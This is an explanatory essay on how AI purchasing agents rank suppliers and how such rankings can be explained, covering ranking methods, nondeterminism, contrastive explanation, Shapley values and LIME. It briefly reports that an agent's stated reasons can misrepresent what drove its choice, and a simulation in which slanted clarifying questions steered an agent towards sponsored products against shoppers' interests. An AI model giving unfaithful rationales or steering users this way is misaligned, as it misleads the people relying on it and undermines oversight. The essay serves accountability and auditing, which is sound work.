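# Explaining why an AI agent ranked one option over another, and who must answer for it

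## How an AI agent ranks options, and who is asked to explain it

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes several steps towards a goal, such as searching, comparing and choosing, with limited human direction. Companies use agents to rank suppliers, job applicants, borrowers and tasks. A ranking orders options by preference and can be based on numerical scores or on the model's direct comparisons. Someone in the company acts on the ranking, and someone may later have to justify it. That duty is part of accountability, the obligation to explain and justify one's conduct to a person or body that can ask questions and impose consequences.

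Surveys give a rough idea of how common such agents are. The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. Much of this is software and IT work. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 7% of the survey's respondents reported scaling agents in human resources and 5% in supply chain or inventory management. Those figures cover every use of agents in each function, so the share of companies whose agents rank applicants or suppliers is unknown and probably smaller.

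### A purchase with three bidders

A manufacturer needs a new source for a machined part. The purchasing manager tells an AI agent to find suppliers and rank the best of them on price, quality history and delivery reliability. The agent ranks Supplier A first, Supplier B second and Supplier C third, and drafts an order to Supplier A. The manager reads a one-page summary and approves the order.

Supplier B, which had quoted a lower price than A for the machined parts, then asks why it lost. An auditor asks whether the choice followed the company's purchasing policy, and how anyone could check. The board mainly wants to know whether management controls a system that spends the company's money.

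*Flowr* (2026) describes a set of AI agents for supermarket chains. One agent compares suppliers on quality history, delivery reliability and pricing, drafts the purchase orders, and submits them to a human for review and approval.

### Where an option can lose

The agent first turns the manager's sentence into requirements. Some are hard constraints, which an option must meet, and others are preferences, which the agent can trade against each other. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (Hallak, Ziser and Chechik, 2026) lists 19 ways in which a model's shopping advice can go wrong, and several of them occur at this step. For example, the model may consider only SUVs when the shopper would also accept a minivan, or treat all-wheel drive as compulsory because the shopper mentioned harsh winters. The same mistake can happen in industrial purchasing. If the manager mentions that the part will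 go into outdoor equipment, and the agent turns this into a requirement for a particular corrosion certificate, it rules out any supplier without the certificate before the search begins.

Instructions also leave things out. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model a manager with several purchasing agents, each missing a specification such as the longest acceptable lead time. An agent can search old orders for the answer or ask the manager, who answers at most one question at a time. Each failed search lowers the chance that the next will succeed, so at some point the agent does better to stop searching and ask. Wang, Liu and Wang assume that any answer an agent finds by searching is correct. A real agent might find a six-week limit in an order from three years ago and exclude a good supplier because of it.

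The wording of a question to the manager can decide which option wins. In a simulation with 40 invented shopping cases, *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) compared a neutral clarifying question with one targeted to favour a sponsored product. The agent chose the sponsored product in 40% of cases after the neutral question and in 70% after the targeted one. Switching to the targeted question left the simulated shopper worse off in 12 cases and better off in none. A question can influence the choice in this way without any false statement about a product. No real shoppers took part, so the size of the effect means little outside the simulation.

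Next the agent retrieves candidates. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) draws on consumer research to point out that a buyer must consider an option before choosing it, and notes that a language model now draws up the short list for the buyer. Search tools also limit the number of candidates. In the test environment in *MMShopBench* (Hao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which was built from a shopping assistant's logs, a text search returns at most ten products, so the agent does not score or compare an eleventh from that search. Sometimes separate software retrieves the candidates. The catalogue of business agents in *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) has one agent for supplier discovery and another for analysing bids. A company with that arrangement might study its bid-analysis agent closely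 and still not learn why a supplier was never considered.

Filtering removes candidates that fail a hard constraint, or seem to. Hao and colleagues' benchmark counts a product as a failure if it violates any mandatory requirement or if the evidence for one is missing. Under such a rule, an out-of-date supplier database can exclude a product just as a missing certificate can. Hao and colleagues also describe products that met every requirement and appeared in the search results, but that the agent left out of its final selection without explicitly rejecting them. Their remedy was to gather everything the searches had returned and check each item against the requirements again.

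Checking an agent's recommendations from outside is difficult. Hallak and colleagues examined 3,129 car recommendations that seven models made in response to requests specifying a drivetrain or a transmission. They confirmed 34 violations and found support for 356 recommendations. The other 2,739 stayed unresolved or fell outside both classes, largely because the exact vehicle or its specification was uncertain.

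The agent compares only the candidates that remain after all these steps. In this case, it then drafts an order, which is usually the first thing the manager sees.

### Scores, pairs and lists

Engineers who build search engines distinguish three methods of ranking items, which *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (2025) calls pointwise, pairwise and listwise.

In pointwise ranking, the model scores each option separately, and ordinary software sorts the scores. *Efficiency-Effectiveness Reranking FLOPs for LLM-based Rerankers* (2025) describes a version for documents that asks the model whether an item is relevant and uses the probability of the answer "Yes" as the score. A reviewer can later see one score per supplier and how large A's lead was. But the scores don't include reasons, and because the model never looked at A and B together, the reviewer has no comparison of the two to examine.

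Pairwise ranking asks for a winner between two options at a time. Three suppliers need three comparisons; thirty need 435. If the company keeps the results, the auditor can look up what happened when A met B. The results can also contradict each other: A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Statisticians call this a circular triad, and there is a quick way to count them. With n options, of which option i wins s_i comparisons, the number of circular triads is

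T = C(n,3) − Σ C(s_i,2)

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k things from n. If the three suppliers win two, one and no comparisons, T is 1 − 1 = 0 and the results fit a single order. If each wins once, T is 1 − 0 = 1 and they fit none. The software must still produce a ranking, so it breaks the circle somehow, and the place of each supplier then depends partly on how it does that.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, used this count to test three small open models on two high-stakes tasks, prioritising homeless households for housing and prioritising patients for emergency care. They measured how consistent each model's comparisons were with one another, and how closely its final ranking matched the ranking from a second run. Llama had the fewest contradictions on all four datasets, while Qwen gave the most stable rankings on all four but had the most contradictions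 on three. A ranking that comes out the same every time may therefore rest on comparisons that contradict one another. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and the published results compare them only with one another, so the study does not show how often a leading model of 2026 would contradict itself.

A listwise method puts all the options into one prompt and gets back an ordered list, as when an agent reads three bids and writes "A, then B, then C". This takes little compute but produces the least information, because the list gives only the order and not the size of the gap between first and second place. For long lists, engineers have the model order overlapping batches or run a tournament, so an option's rank can also depend on which others were in its batch.

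The order in which options are presented can also affect an agent's choice. When Hallak and colleagues showed models two cars and then swapped their positions, the smallest Llama model picked whichever car came first, both before and after the swap, in 94 of 367 trials. The larger models kept their original recommendation far more often, but not always.

### Why there is no rule to look up

Older expert systems could show how they reached a conclusion. MYCIN, a 1970s research program for diagnosing bloodstream infections, ran on rules that people had written, and it could list the rules behind a particular diagnosis. A language model's behaviour comes from training on data. Training adjusts billions of numbers, known as weights, until the model's output improves, and nobody writes a rule that delivery outweighs price. The manager's instructions may state such a priority, but how the model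 applied it to these three bids depends on the weights, and the auditor would learn nothing from reading those one by one.

An agent may not have a single hidden ranking of its options. Statistical models of preference commonly assume that each option has one underlying score and that inconsistent choices are noise around it. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested this assumption and found that, even with the prompt and order of presentation fixed, models' choices formed cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, to a degree that noise could not explain. If supplier choices behave the same way, the question of which supplier an agent really prefers has no single answer.

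On top of this, the same prompt can produce different orderings. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It computes a score z for every possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and usually draws one at random. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives the standard formula:

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

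Here T is a setting called temperature. Suppose the next token will name the winning supplier, and the only candidates are A, with a score of 2.0, and B, with a score of 1.6. At a temperature of 1, the model selects A about 60% of the time. At 0.1, it selects A about 98% of the time, and as the temperature approaches zero, the probability of selecting A approaches 100%.

In practice, some variation remains even at temperature zero. The setting has no effect on a few models. For example, *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that the DeepSeek R1 model, given the same prompt twice at temperature zero, produced reasoning that differed in length by about 13%. The bigger cause, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains, is that servers process different customers' requests together in batches. The size of the batch changes the order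 in which the processor adds numbers, and because computers round as they go, the total changes slightly. Software that removes this effect exists, but a company that rents a model over the internet cannot assume that its provider runs it.

These differences are tiny and mostly harmless. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured them across several processors and models and found a negligible effect on tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1, but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. The study did not look at rankings, but it seems reasonable to infer that rankings flip most easily when options are nearly tied. Those are the decisions a losing bidder has most reason to contest.

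### What counts as an explanation

Because there is no rule to consult, most explanations of an agent's ranking are post-hoc, which means they are produced after the decision by a method separate from the process that made it. An explanation is faithful if it identifies what produced the decision and plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and it can be either one without the other.

Suppose the model ranked A first mainly because A's bid came first in the prompt. A summary that credits A's delivery record would be plausible, especially if the record is good, but it would be unfaithful. A faithful summary would cite the bid's position, which would satisfy nobody, though it is the explanation the company most needs. The agent's own written reasoning isn't enough to show which explanation is faithful, because a model's stated reasons can misrepresent what drove its answer.

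### Who can see what

Suppose the manufacturer bought its agent from a software vendor that built it on another company's model. Five parties then contribute to the ranking, and each sees a different part of it.

| Party | Role in the purchase | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the language model | The weights, the training data and general test results; not the manufacturer's purchasing policy or its reasons for buying |
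| Software vendor | Builds the purchasing agent around the model | The agent's standing instructions, search limits and filters, and whatever logs the contract lets it keep; not the weights, unless the developer has published them |
| Deployer (the EU AI Act's word for the organisation that uses an AI system) | Here the manufacturer, which sets the agent to work | Its own policy, supplier data and settings, and the logs that the vendor's product makes available |
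| Approving manager | Gives the instruction and signs off the order | The instruction, the summary, and the scores or shortlist on the screen |
| Senior executive | Answers to the board for purchasing | Reports on costs, volumes and incidents; seldom an individual ranking |

The manager is in an awkward position. The trade publication TechTarget notes that a person who makes the final call may see only what the software has selected, summarised or ranked, and it recommends that companies record what the reviewer saw. In the example, the manager signs for A without any sign that a fourth supplier dropped out at the search stage or that the agent added a certificate to the requirements.

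Many companies have not settled when such a signature is needed. *Cost is where AI delivers the least value in procurement* (Gibson, 2026) describes a survey of 213 procurement executives by the research firm Gartner in March and April 2026. MHL News' *AI Not Reducing Purchasing Cost for Supply Chain* reports that only 18% of the executives' organisations had fully defined when AI may operate on its own and when a human must approve, the lowest figure among the seven organisational changes in the survey.

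## What is being asked: why this option rather than that one

When Supplier B asks why A ranked above it, the purchasing manager can give a true answer that doesn't address what B wants to know, because the question can mean several things. B may want to know what caused the agent to put A first. It may doubt that A is the better supplier. Or it may object to the criteria and want to know why a manufacturer that advertises its environmental record bases half of the score on price.

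### Three questions in one sentence

Each question needs its own evidence. The agent's instructions, its inputs and the model produced the ranking. Whether A is better depends on facts about the suppliers, such as how many of A's parts fail inspection next year, and an agent can pick the better supplier for a bad reason. People in the company choose the criteria, and the person who can defend those criteria may never have seen this ranking.

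An answer to the wrong question is hard to spot because it is often true. If B asks what caused the ranking and the manager replies that A has supplied aircraft makers for twenty years, that is a reason to think well of A, but it may have played no part in the ranking. If an auditor asks whether A was a good choice and receives a printout showing that A scored 69 and B 67, the scores explain the order but don't show that it was right, since someone may have entered A's freight charge wrongly. If a board member asks why price matters so much, saying that A won on price does not answer the question.

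*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys research in philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to each other. It uses "justification" to mean an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how anyone reached it. It also reports the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "why" in the sense of "how come?" and "why" in the sense of "what for?". Planets are round because of physics and not for any purpose, while ball bearings are round because a designer had a use for round ones. An agent's ranking has a "how come?" answer even if nobody decided that A should beat B. The "what for?" question is for the manufacturer to answer, because its managers chose to rank suppliers this way and presumably had a purpose.

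A conversation can move from one kind of question to another. Miller invents an exchange with a program that identifies spiders and insects in pictures. The user asks why a picture shows a spider instead of a beetle, and the program cites the eight legs. Asked how it knows that spiders have eight legs, it cites its training data. When the user objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, the program replies that its function is only to classify arthropods, which is a fact about what people built it for. B's conversation with the manager could move in the same way from the price score, to how the company calculated it, to why price counts for half.

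### Rather than what?

B wants to know which difference between A and itself put A first. An answer to "why A rather than B?" that cites such a difference is a contrastive explanation. B is not asking for every cause of A's first place, which would include the founding of A and the invention of the language model.

In *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), the philosopher Peter Lipton starts from the view that explaining something means giving its cause. He defends this view partly by arguing that we can give a cause without giving a law, and can know a cause without knowing what caused it. Both points apply well to learned systems such as language models. A manager could establish that price put A ahead without having a rule to cite or knowing why training left the model so sensitive to price.

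Lipton calls what happened the "fact" and the alternative the "foil". Under his Difference Condition, which Miller quotes, an explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart for Q. Lipton's example in *Making a Difference* is the philosopher David Lewis, who went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979. An invitation from Monash explains the choice only if Oxford did not invite him too. If both invited him, the Monash invitation is still a cause of his going there, but it doesn't explain why he preferred Monash. Similarly, a quality certificate may be the reason A reached the shortlist, and it explains why A beat a firm without one, but not why A beat B if B holds the same certificate.

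A different foil can therefore call for a different explanation. In Lipton's example of a famine in India, a drought may explain why the famine happened that year rather than in other years, while a lack of food reserves may explain why it happened in India rather than elsewhere. Miller's survey includes a similar distinction between comparing two objects and comparing one object at two times. Suppose B won the contract last year and asks why it lost this year. The software vendor might have switched to a new model. Because that switch affected A and B alike, it would be a poor explanation of why A was ranked above B, but it could fully explain why B lost this year after winning last year.

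People often leave the foil unsaid. Miller notes that "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" could mean why the door rather than the window, or why Elizabeth rather than Michael, and that a system may have to ask or guess which is meant. B's complaint could likewise mean that the manufacturer should have chosen B or that it should have split the order, and the manager would do well to find out which before replying.

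Philosophers disagree about how widely this account applies. Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* describes one camp that considers all scientific explanations contrastive, another that considers none of them genuinely so, and a view that the dispute is only about language. The dispute matters little for rankings, because a ranking always compares an option with its alternatives.

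### One winner, two reasons for losing

Suppose that the manufacturer's policy fixes a formula and the agent follows it exactly. Each supplier gets from 0 to 100 points on price, reliability and sustainability, where more is better, and

score = 0.5 × price + 0.3 × reliability + 0.2 × sustainability

The price score covers the full delivered cost, including freight and tooling, so A can score better than B even though B quoted less for the parts.

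| Supplier | Price | Reliability | Sustainability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 40 | 69 |
| B | 60 | 90 | 50 | 67 |
| C | 100 | 30 | 20 | 63 |

A's 69 points consist of 40 from price, 21 from reliability and 8 from sustainability. Someone who looks only at A's score might tell B that A won on price and reliability, the two largest items. Subtracting the other suppliers' points from A's gives a different explanation.

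| Comparison | Price | Reliability | Sustainability | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +10 | −6 | −2 | +2 |
| A against C | −10 | +12 | +4 | +6 |

Reliability adds 21 points to A's score and 27 to B's, so it counts against A in the comparison with B. In the comparison with C, reliability is A's biggest advantage. B lost on price, but C had the best price of all. If the manager sends both of them a letter saying that A won on price, that explanation will be true for B but not for C.

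*RankSHAP* (2024) describes a method called ShaRP that makes a related distinction. It can explain an item's score, its rank or its place among the top few. An explanation of A's score would list reliability as a strength, which would understandably confuse B.

Lipton left open what an explanation should include when several differences work against each other, as they do between A and B. Subtracting B's points from A's on each criterion answers the question here, because A's advantage on price is larger than its two disadvantages combined. This works only because each criterion adds its points regardless of the others. When factors interact, it may not be possible to divide the difference in total score among them.

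### Several true answers

B would have beaten A with a price score above 64, a reliability score above 96.7 or a sustainability score above 60, if nothing else had changed. The manager could truthfully put any of these in the letter.

These explanations are not equally good, though. "You would have won with a sustainability score above 60" suggests that B scored lower than A on sustainability, but B had 50 and A had 40. The reliability explanation has the same problem. B could have won by improving on either measure, but only the price explanation identifies something that A had and B lacked, as Lipton's condition requires.

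According to Miller, people rarely give or expect a complete list of causes. They select one or two, and they tend to prefer unusual ones. In his example, faulty seals explain the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger better than the oxygen in the atmosphere does, because every launch has oxygen. People can also select causes out of self-interest. Miller points out that the explainer and the listener may have different goals, and that an explainer who wants to win trust might prefer a convincing explanation to a more likely one. A manager who would rather not discuss how the company calculates freight has a reason to choose the sustainability sentence, and B could not prove it false.

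A ranking can also be explained by showing how a different formula would rank the same bids. *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions* (Standke, Gatterbauer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explanations that cite an item's values from those that cite the ranking function, for example its weights. If price counted for less than about 44%, with reliability and sustainability sharing the rest in the same proportion as before, B would come first. With three equal weights, B would win by 66.7 to 63.3. So "You lost because price counts for half" correctly states the cause. B can then ask why price counts for half, and whoever set the weights has to answer, because the reason can't be calculated from the bids.

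How much a weight matters depends on how one measures the change in the ranking. Standke and colleagues test alternative weights and measure how many pairs swap places, whether the group at the top changes, and how far one particular item moves. Suppose the manufacturer cuts the weight on price to 40%. B then scores 68.4, A 66.8 and C 55.6. Only one of the three pairs has swapped, but B would now get the contract. A shortlist of two would still contain the same names, so an auditor who checks shortlists would conclude that the weight hardly matters.

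### When a third bid reverses the order

The formula scores each supplier by itself, so A scores 69 and B scores 67 whether or not C bids. Under some other methods, C's bid could change A's and B's scores.

Suppose the manufacturer instead rescales each criterion so that the best bid on the list gets 100 and the others get a proportion of that. With only A and B on the list, A gets 100 for price and B gets 75. B gets 100 for both reliability and sustainability, while A gets 77.8 and 80. With the same weights, A wins by 89.3 to 87.5.

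C then submits a bid with an excellent price but little else to recommend it. C now sets the standard for price, so A's price score falls from 100 to 80 and B's from 75 to 60. This takes 10 points off A's total but only 7.5 off B's. The new totals are 80.0 for B, 79.3 for A and 68.0 for C. C comes last, but its bid has moved the order from A to B.

If A now asks why it lost to B, a full explanation has to include C's bid and the decision to score suppliers against each other. Neither A's bid nor B's has changed, so comparing those two is not enough, and C's bid would have made no difference if each supplier had been scored independently.

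A listwise ranking by an agent may depend on the other bids in a similar way, but there is no formula to inspect for this. The agent's earlier steps therefore matter even in a dispute between two shortlisted suppliers, because a search that returns one more or one fewer weak candidate could decide which of them wins. Someone can test this by removing C and running the comparison again, but a single rerun would prove little because the same prompt can produce different orderings.

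### Factors that were needed and factors that were enough

People who ask for "the deciding factor" may mean a necessary factor or a sufficient one. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) defines both for decisions by language models. A factor is necessary if changing it would change the result, and sufficient if keeping it while removing the other changeable information would preserve the result.

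When the original formula compares only suppliers A and B, the difference in price is necessary for A's win, because B would win by 8 points if their price scores were equal. It is also sufficient, because A would win by 10 points if they differed only in price. The difference in reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient. Without it, A would still win by 8 points, and if the suppliers differed only in reliability, B would win.

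A factor can also be sufficient without being necessary. If A's reliability score were 100 instead of 70, A would lead B by 10 points on price and 3 on reliability, and trail by 2 on sustainability. Either lead would be enough for A to win if the suppliers were equal on everything else. Neither is necessary, because A would still win by 1 point with equal prices and by 8 with equal reliability. The manager could truthfully tell B that price alone would have been enough for A to win, but not that A would have lost without its price advantage. In conversation, people easily move from the first claim to the second.

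Whether a factor is necessary also depends on how much it is changed, so anyone who calls a factor necessary should say how large a change they mean. In the original example, taking 5 points off A's price score lowers its total to 66.5, behind B, while taking 5 points off its reliability score lowers its total to 67.5, still ahead. But if A's reliability score fell to zero, its total would drop to 48 and A would lose. A's reliability score is therefore necessary under a drastic change but not under a small one, even though B is the more reliable supplier. In their main test on financial advisers, Pawar and colleagues replace a client's detail with the most different valid value, and they try milder replacements separately.

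Sufficiency depends on which other options are being ranked. A's price is enough to beat B when everything else is equal, but not enough for first place if C is on the list, because C's price is better. Pawar and colleagues measure sufficiency with a fixed pool of advisers and state that their results are relative to that pool.

### Predicting a choice, giving a rationale and explaining it

These questions were easy to answer with the weighted score, because anyone with the formula could recalculate the result. With a learned system, the manager may have only past rankings and fluently worded reasons for them.

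Wenshuo Wang (2026) argues in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* that when language models are used to account for human decisions, researchers too easily treat three achievements as one. Predicting a decision means getting the choice right. Generating a rationale means producing a coherent and plausible account of it. Explaining the decision means giving an account that evidence links to what actually produced or shaped the choice. A system can do the first two well and fail at the third, for instance by predicting choices from correlations and then adding a persuasive story.

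Suppose the manufacturer's software always lists bids from cheapest to most expensive, and an agent always picks the first one. An analyst looks at a hundred past orders and concludes that the agent chooses the lowest price. That rule predicts every order correctly. "Chosen for value for money" would be a plausible rationale for each order, and the suppliers would probably accept it. But the explanation is wrong, and another hundred orders in the same format would not reveal the mistake. Shuffling the bids would reveal it, because the agent would still pick the first bid even when another was cheaper.

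Wang's requirements for an explanation are a more careful version of this test. The claim should specify what it is about, such as which information the decision-maker used. The evidence should suit that claim and distinguish it from weaker accounts that would fit the same choices, and the conclusion should not extend beyond the cases tested. In Wang's example, a model predicts which gambles people accept and writes that they are averse to losses. Accurate predictions do not show loss aversion, because a general dislike of risk could produce many of the same choices. Researchers would need to test gambles for which the two accounts predict different choices, or change what counts as a loss and see whether people choose differently.

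An agent's ranking is in one way easier to investigate than a person's choice. When a language model explains a person's decision, its account has to match what happened in the person, and even a faithful report of the model's own computation doesn't show that it does. The computation behind an agent's ranking is part of what the company wants explained, and engineers can rerun the model on altered bids with no record of the first round.

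Wang considers the objection that people are no better at this. Psychologists have found that people can give convincing reasons for a choice even after experimenters have secretly switched its outcome, and a human buyer who preferred A might be just as wrong about why. Wang replies that this calls for more caution, since researchers already treat people's reports about their own decisions as evidence that needs checking.

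Another view is that a rationale counts as an explanation if it helps someone understand a decision, contest it or act on it. Wang accepts this use of the word but distinguishes it from the stronger claim about causes. For a losing bidder the two are hard to separate, because a rationale that gives the wrong cause is also bad advice. A supplier whose bid the agent rejected in the sorted-list example might respond to such a rationale by spending a year improving its quality record, when the agent had picked whichever bid came first.

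## Calculating reasons after the fact: feature attribution and counterfactuals

The manager could subtract B's points from A's because the purchasing formula added its criteria separately. Learned systems rarely do this, but engineers can still run them on altered bids and record how the output changes. Two kinds of method derive reasons from those runs. Feature attribution assigns each input a number for its share of the output. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the result to change. A company can avoid part of the problem by using a model simple enough to read directly, which rules out language models.

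### Dividing a lead between factors that interact

Take a system that multiplies its two criteria, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

score = price × reliability

The agent scores each option by multiplying its ratings for price and reliability. Option A is rated 0.8 for price and 0.7 for reliability, so it scores 0.56. Option B is rated 0.6 and 0.9, so it scores 0.54. The seller of option B wants to know how much of A's 0.02 lead came from price.

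One way to find out is to change B's bid into A's one value at a time. Changing the price first raises the score from 0.54 to 0.72, a gain of 0.18, and changing reliability then lowers it by 0.16. In the other order, changing reliability lowers the score by 0.12, and changing the price then raises it by 0.14. The price change adds more when it comes first because a good price counts for more when the supplier is also reliable.

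The game theorist Lloyd Shapley faced the same difficulty in dividing a joint payoff among players, and his solution was to average over every possible order. Here price gets +0.16 and reliability gets −0.14, which add up to the lead of 0.02. In general, the Shapley value of input i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs, S runs over every group of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S have A's values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the group S comes before i. With two inputs there are two orders, and each gets a weight of one half.

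In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee built this into SHAP, a method for explaining machine-learning models. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) summarises the three properties they wanted: the attributions should add up to the model's output, a missing input should get zero, and an input whose contribution grows when the model changes should not get a smaller attribution. Only the Shapley value has all three. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that this uniqueness depends on people choosing a suitable v and a suitable starting point for the comparison.

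Computation is another constraint. An exact calculation covers every combination of inputs, 1,024 for ten criteria and more than a billion for thirty, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of them. With an agent, each combination may require a new call to a language model.

### Compared with what?

The calculation above filled in missing values from B's bid. SHAP software commonly uses a collection of past cases instead, so the attributions add up to the difference between the output being explained and the average output, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) sets out. To keep the arithmetic short, this example replaces that collection with one typical supplier, which has 0.5 on both criteria and an overall score of 0.25.

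| Comparison | Price | Reliability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against the typical supplier | +0.18 | +0.13 | +0.31 |
| B against the typical supplier | +0.07 | +0.22 | +0.29 |
| First row minus second row | +0.11 | −0.09 | +0.02 |
| A directly against B | +0.16 | −0.14 | +0.02 |

The last two rows explain the same lead with different numbers, and neither is wrong. The direct comparison suits B's question better, because B did not ask how either company differs from a typical supplier. But an analyst who runs the software on each bid separately and subtracts the results will get +0.11 and −0.09, and may not realise that another split exists.

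The choice can matter much more in real data. Xu, Chau and Burden (2025), in *From Abstract to Actionable*, trained a model to predict house prices and explained its prediction for a 1,360-square-foot house in two ways. When they filled in missing features without regard to the features they kept, the house's floor area lowered the predicted price by about $97,000. When they filled in values that fitted the remaining features, it lowered the price by about $316,000. The first approach can create houses that could hardly exist, such as one with a tiny floor area and six bathrooms. The second keeps the houses realistic but can credit a feature the model does not use if that feature is correlated with one it does use.

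Xu and colleagues also point out that a reader can't tell what floor area the $97,000 is measured against. They propose comparing each house with one named, similar house, much as an estate agent does. If the two houses swap roles, each attribution keeps its size and changes its sign. A feature that is the same in both houses gets an attribution of zero. This is close to a numerical version of Lipton's Difference Condition, since a certificate that both A and B hold would also get zero.

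In a dispute over a ranking, B is the comparator because B is the one asking. Xu and colleagues prefer similar pairs, partly because mixing features of very different cases produces unrealistic ones. If A is a large factory and B a small workshop, the agent may never have encountered a bid with the workshop's price and the factory's volume, yet its response to that bid would still count toward the average.

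### A simple model around one decision

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of one input and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum, to the results, giving more influence to copies closer to the original. This simple model is called a local surrogate, and its weights are the explanation.

For small changes around A's bid, LIME would find roughly

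score ≈ 0.56 + 0.7 × (price − 0.8) + 0.8 × (reliability − 0.7)

According to the surrogate, a little more reliability would help A slightly more than the same improvement in price, but reliability had a negative Shapley value in the comparison with B. Both results are right, because the surrogate describes the effect of a small change to A, while the Shapley values describe how A's existing bid differs from B's.

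The surrogate becomes unreliable further from A. Given B's price and reliability, it outputs 0.58, which would rank B above A, but the model itself gives B 0.54. If a manager used A's surrogate to explain why A beat B, the explanation would predict that B beat A.

### From a score to a ranking

Feature attribution and counterfactuals both need a number to explain. In pointwise ranking, this can be the supplier's score, and in pairwise ranking, it can be the probability that the model picks A over B. A rank alone is a poor target because A can stay first through many small changes to the input and then suddenly drop to second.

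Subtracting two suppliers' attributions, as in the third row of the table, also assumes that the choices fit a single ranking. According to *Explaining Preferences with Shapley Values* (2022), this seldom happens in practice, and the subtraction is incorrect when it doesn't. The paper instead attributes the preference between the two options directly. It tests this method on 40,000 simulated matches in which the deciding variable depended on which groups the two competitors came from, so a quality that won one match could be irrelevant in the next. Researchers have found cycles in language models' choices, which no single ranking can fit, so the problem probably affects agents that compare suppliers in pairs.

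Other work uses SHAP to credit something other than an option's features, or to explain a different kind of result. Standke and colleagues apply SHAP to the parameters of a ranking function, so it measures the contribution of the weight on price rather than that of A's price. This suits a board member who wants to know how much the company's own policy shaped the order. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) extends a revised version of SHAP to what it calls ranking models, which choose the highest of several outputs. This can help explain which option came first, but not the order of the others.

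An attribution can credit only the inputs that the analyst varied. In the earlier example, software lists bids from cheapest to most expensive and the agent always picks the first one. If an analyst changes the prices before the software sorts them, price gets all the credit, because a cheaper bid moves up the list and wins. If the analyst changes the prices in the finished prompt and leaves the order alone, price gets no credit. Changing the order would then give all the credit to position. Changing prices before the sort tests the manufacturer's whole system, while changing the finished prompt tests the model, and the analyst should report which one was tested.

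### Methods that disagree

In practice, people run several methods and compare them. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

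The researchers then measured the disagreement by applying six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, to models trained on four datasets. For a neural network that predicted a defendant's criminal-risk label from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in broadly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a credit dataset with 20 features. On news articles, where each word was a feature, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the 11 most important words.

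Bids are mostly text, so the news result is the most relevant to a purchasing agent, although the model was a small, now old-fashioned network. The analyst also has to decide whether the features of a bid should be words, clauses or whole criteria. Deleting single words from a delivery guarantee might produce bids that make no sense. On photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked larger patches of the image similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. This suggests larger units may help, but the study did not test that on text.

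Some disagreement is harmless, because LIME and SHAP can both be right and give different numbers, as the two-supplier example showed. Of the 25 data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 24 said that values from different methods were not directly comparable. But when practitioners in a separate online study looked at pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide. A manager who has six explanations and no rule for choosing among them can send B the most convenient one.

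*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree more, with a setting to control how much. The manager would then have fewer conflicting explanations to deal with, but two methods can agree and both mislead. A company that rents its language model and has no part in training it can't use this approach. The paper treats explanations only as signals to use alongside other checks.

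### What an attribution does not say about the next bid

A positive number for price does not necessarily mean that a better price would raise a supplier's score, though a supplier that sees one will probably conclude that it does. Imagine a model that uses only a price rating, where a higher rating means a cheaper bid, and that scores very cheap bids lower. Its score is 0.3 at a typical rating of 0.5, 0.7 at a rating of 0.7, and 0.5 at a rating of 0.8. With a single input, the Shapley value is the output minus the typical output, so for a supplier rated 0.8, the value for price is 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2. Cutting the price further would still lower that supplier's score.

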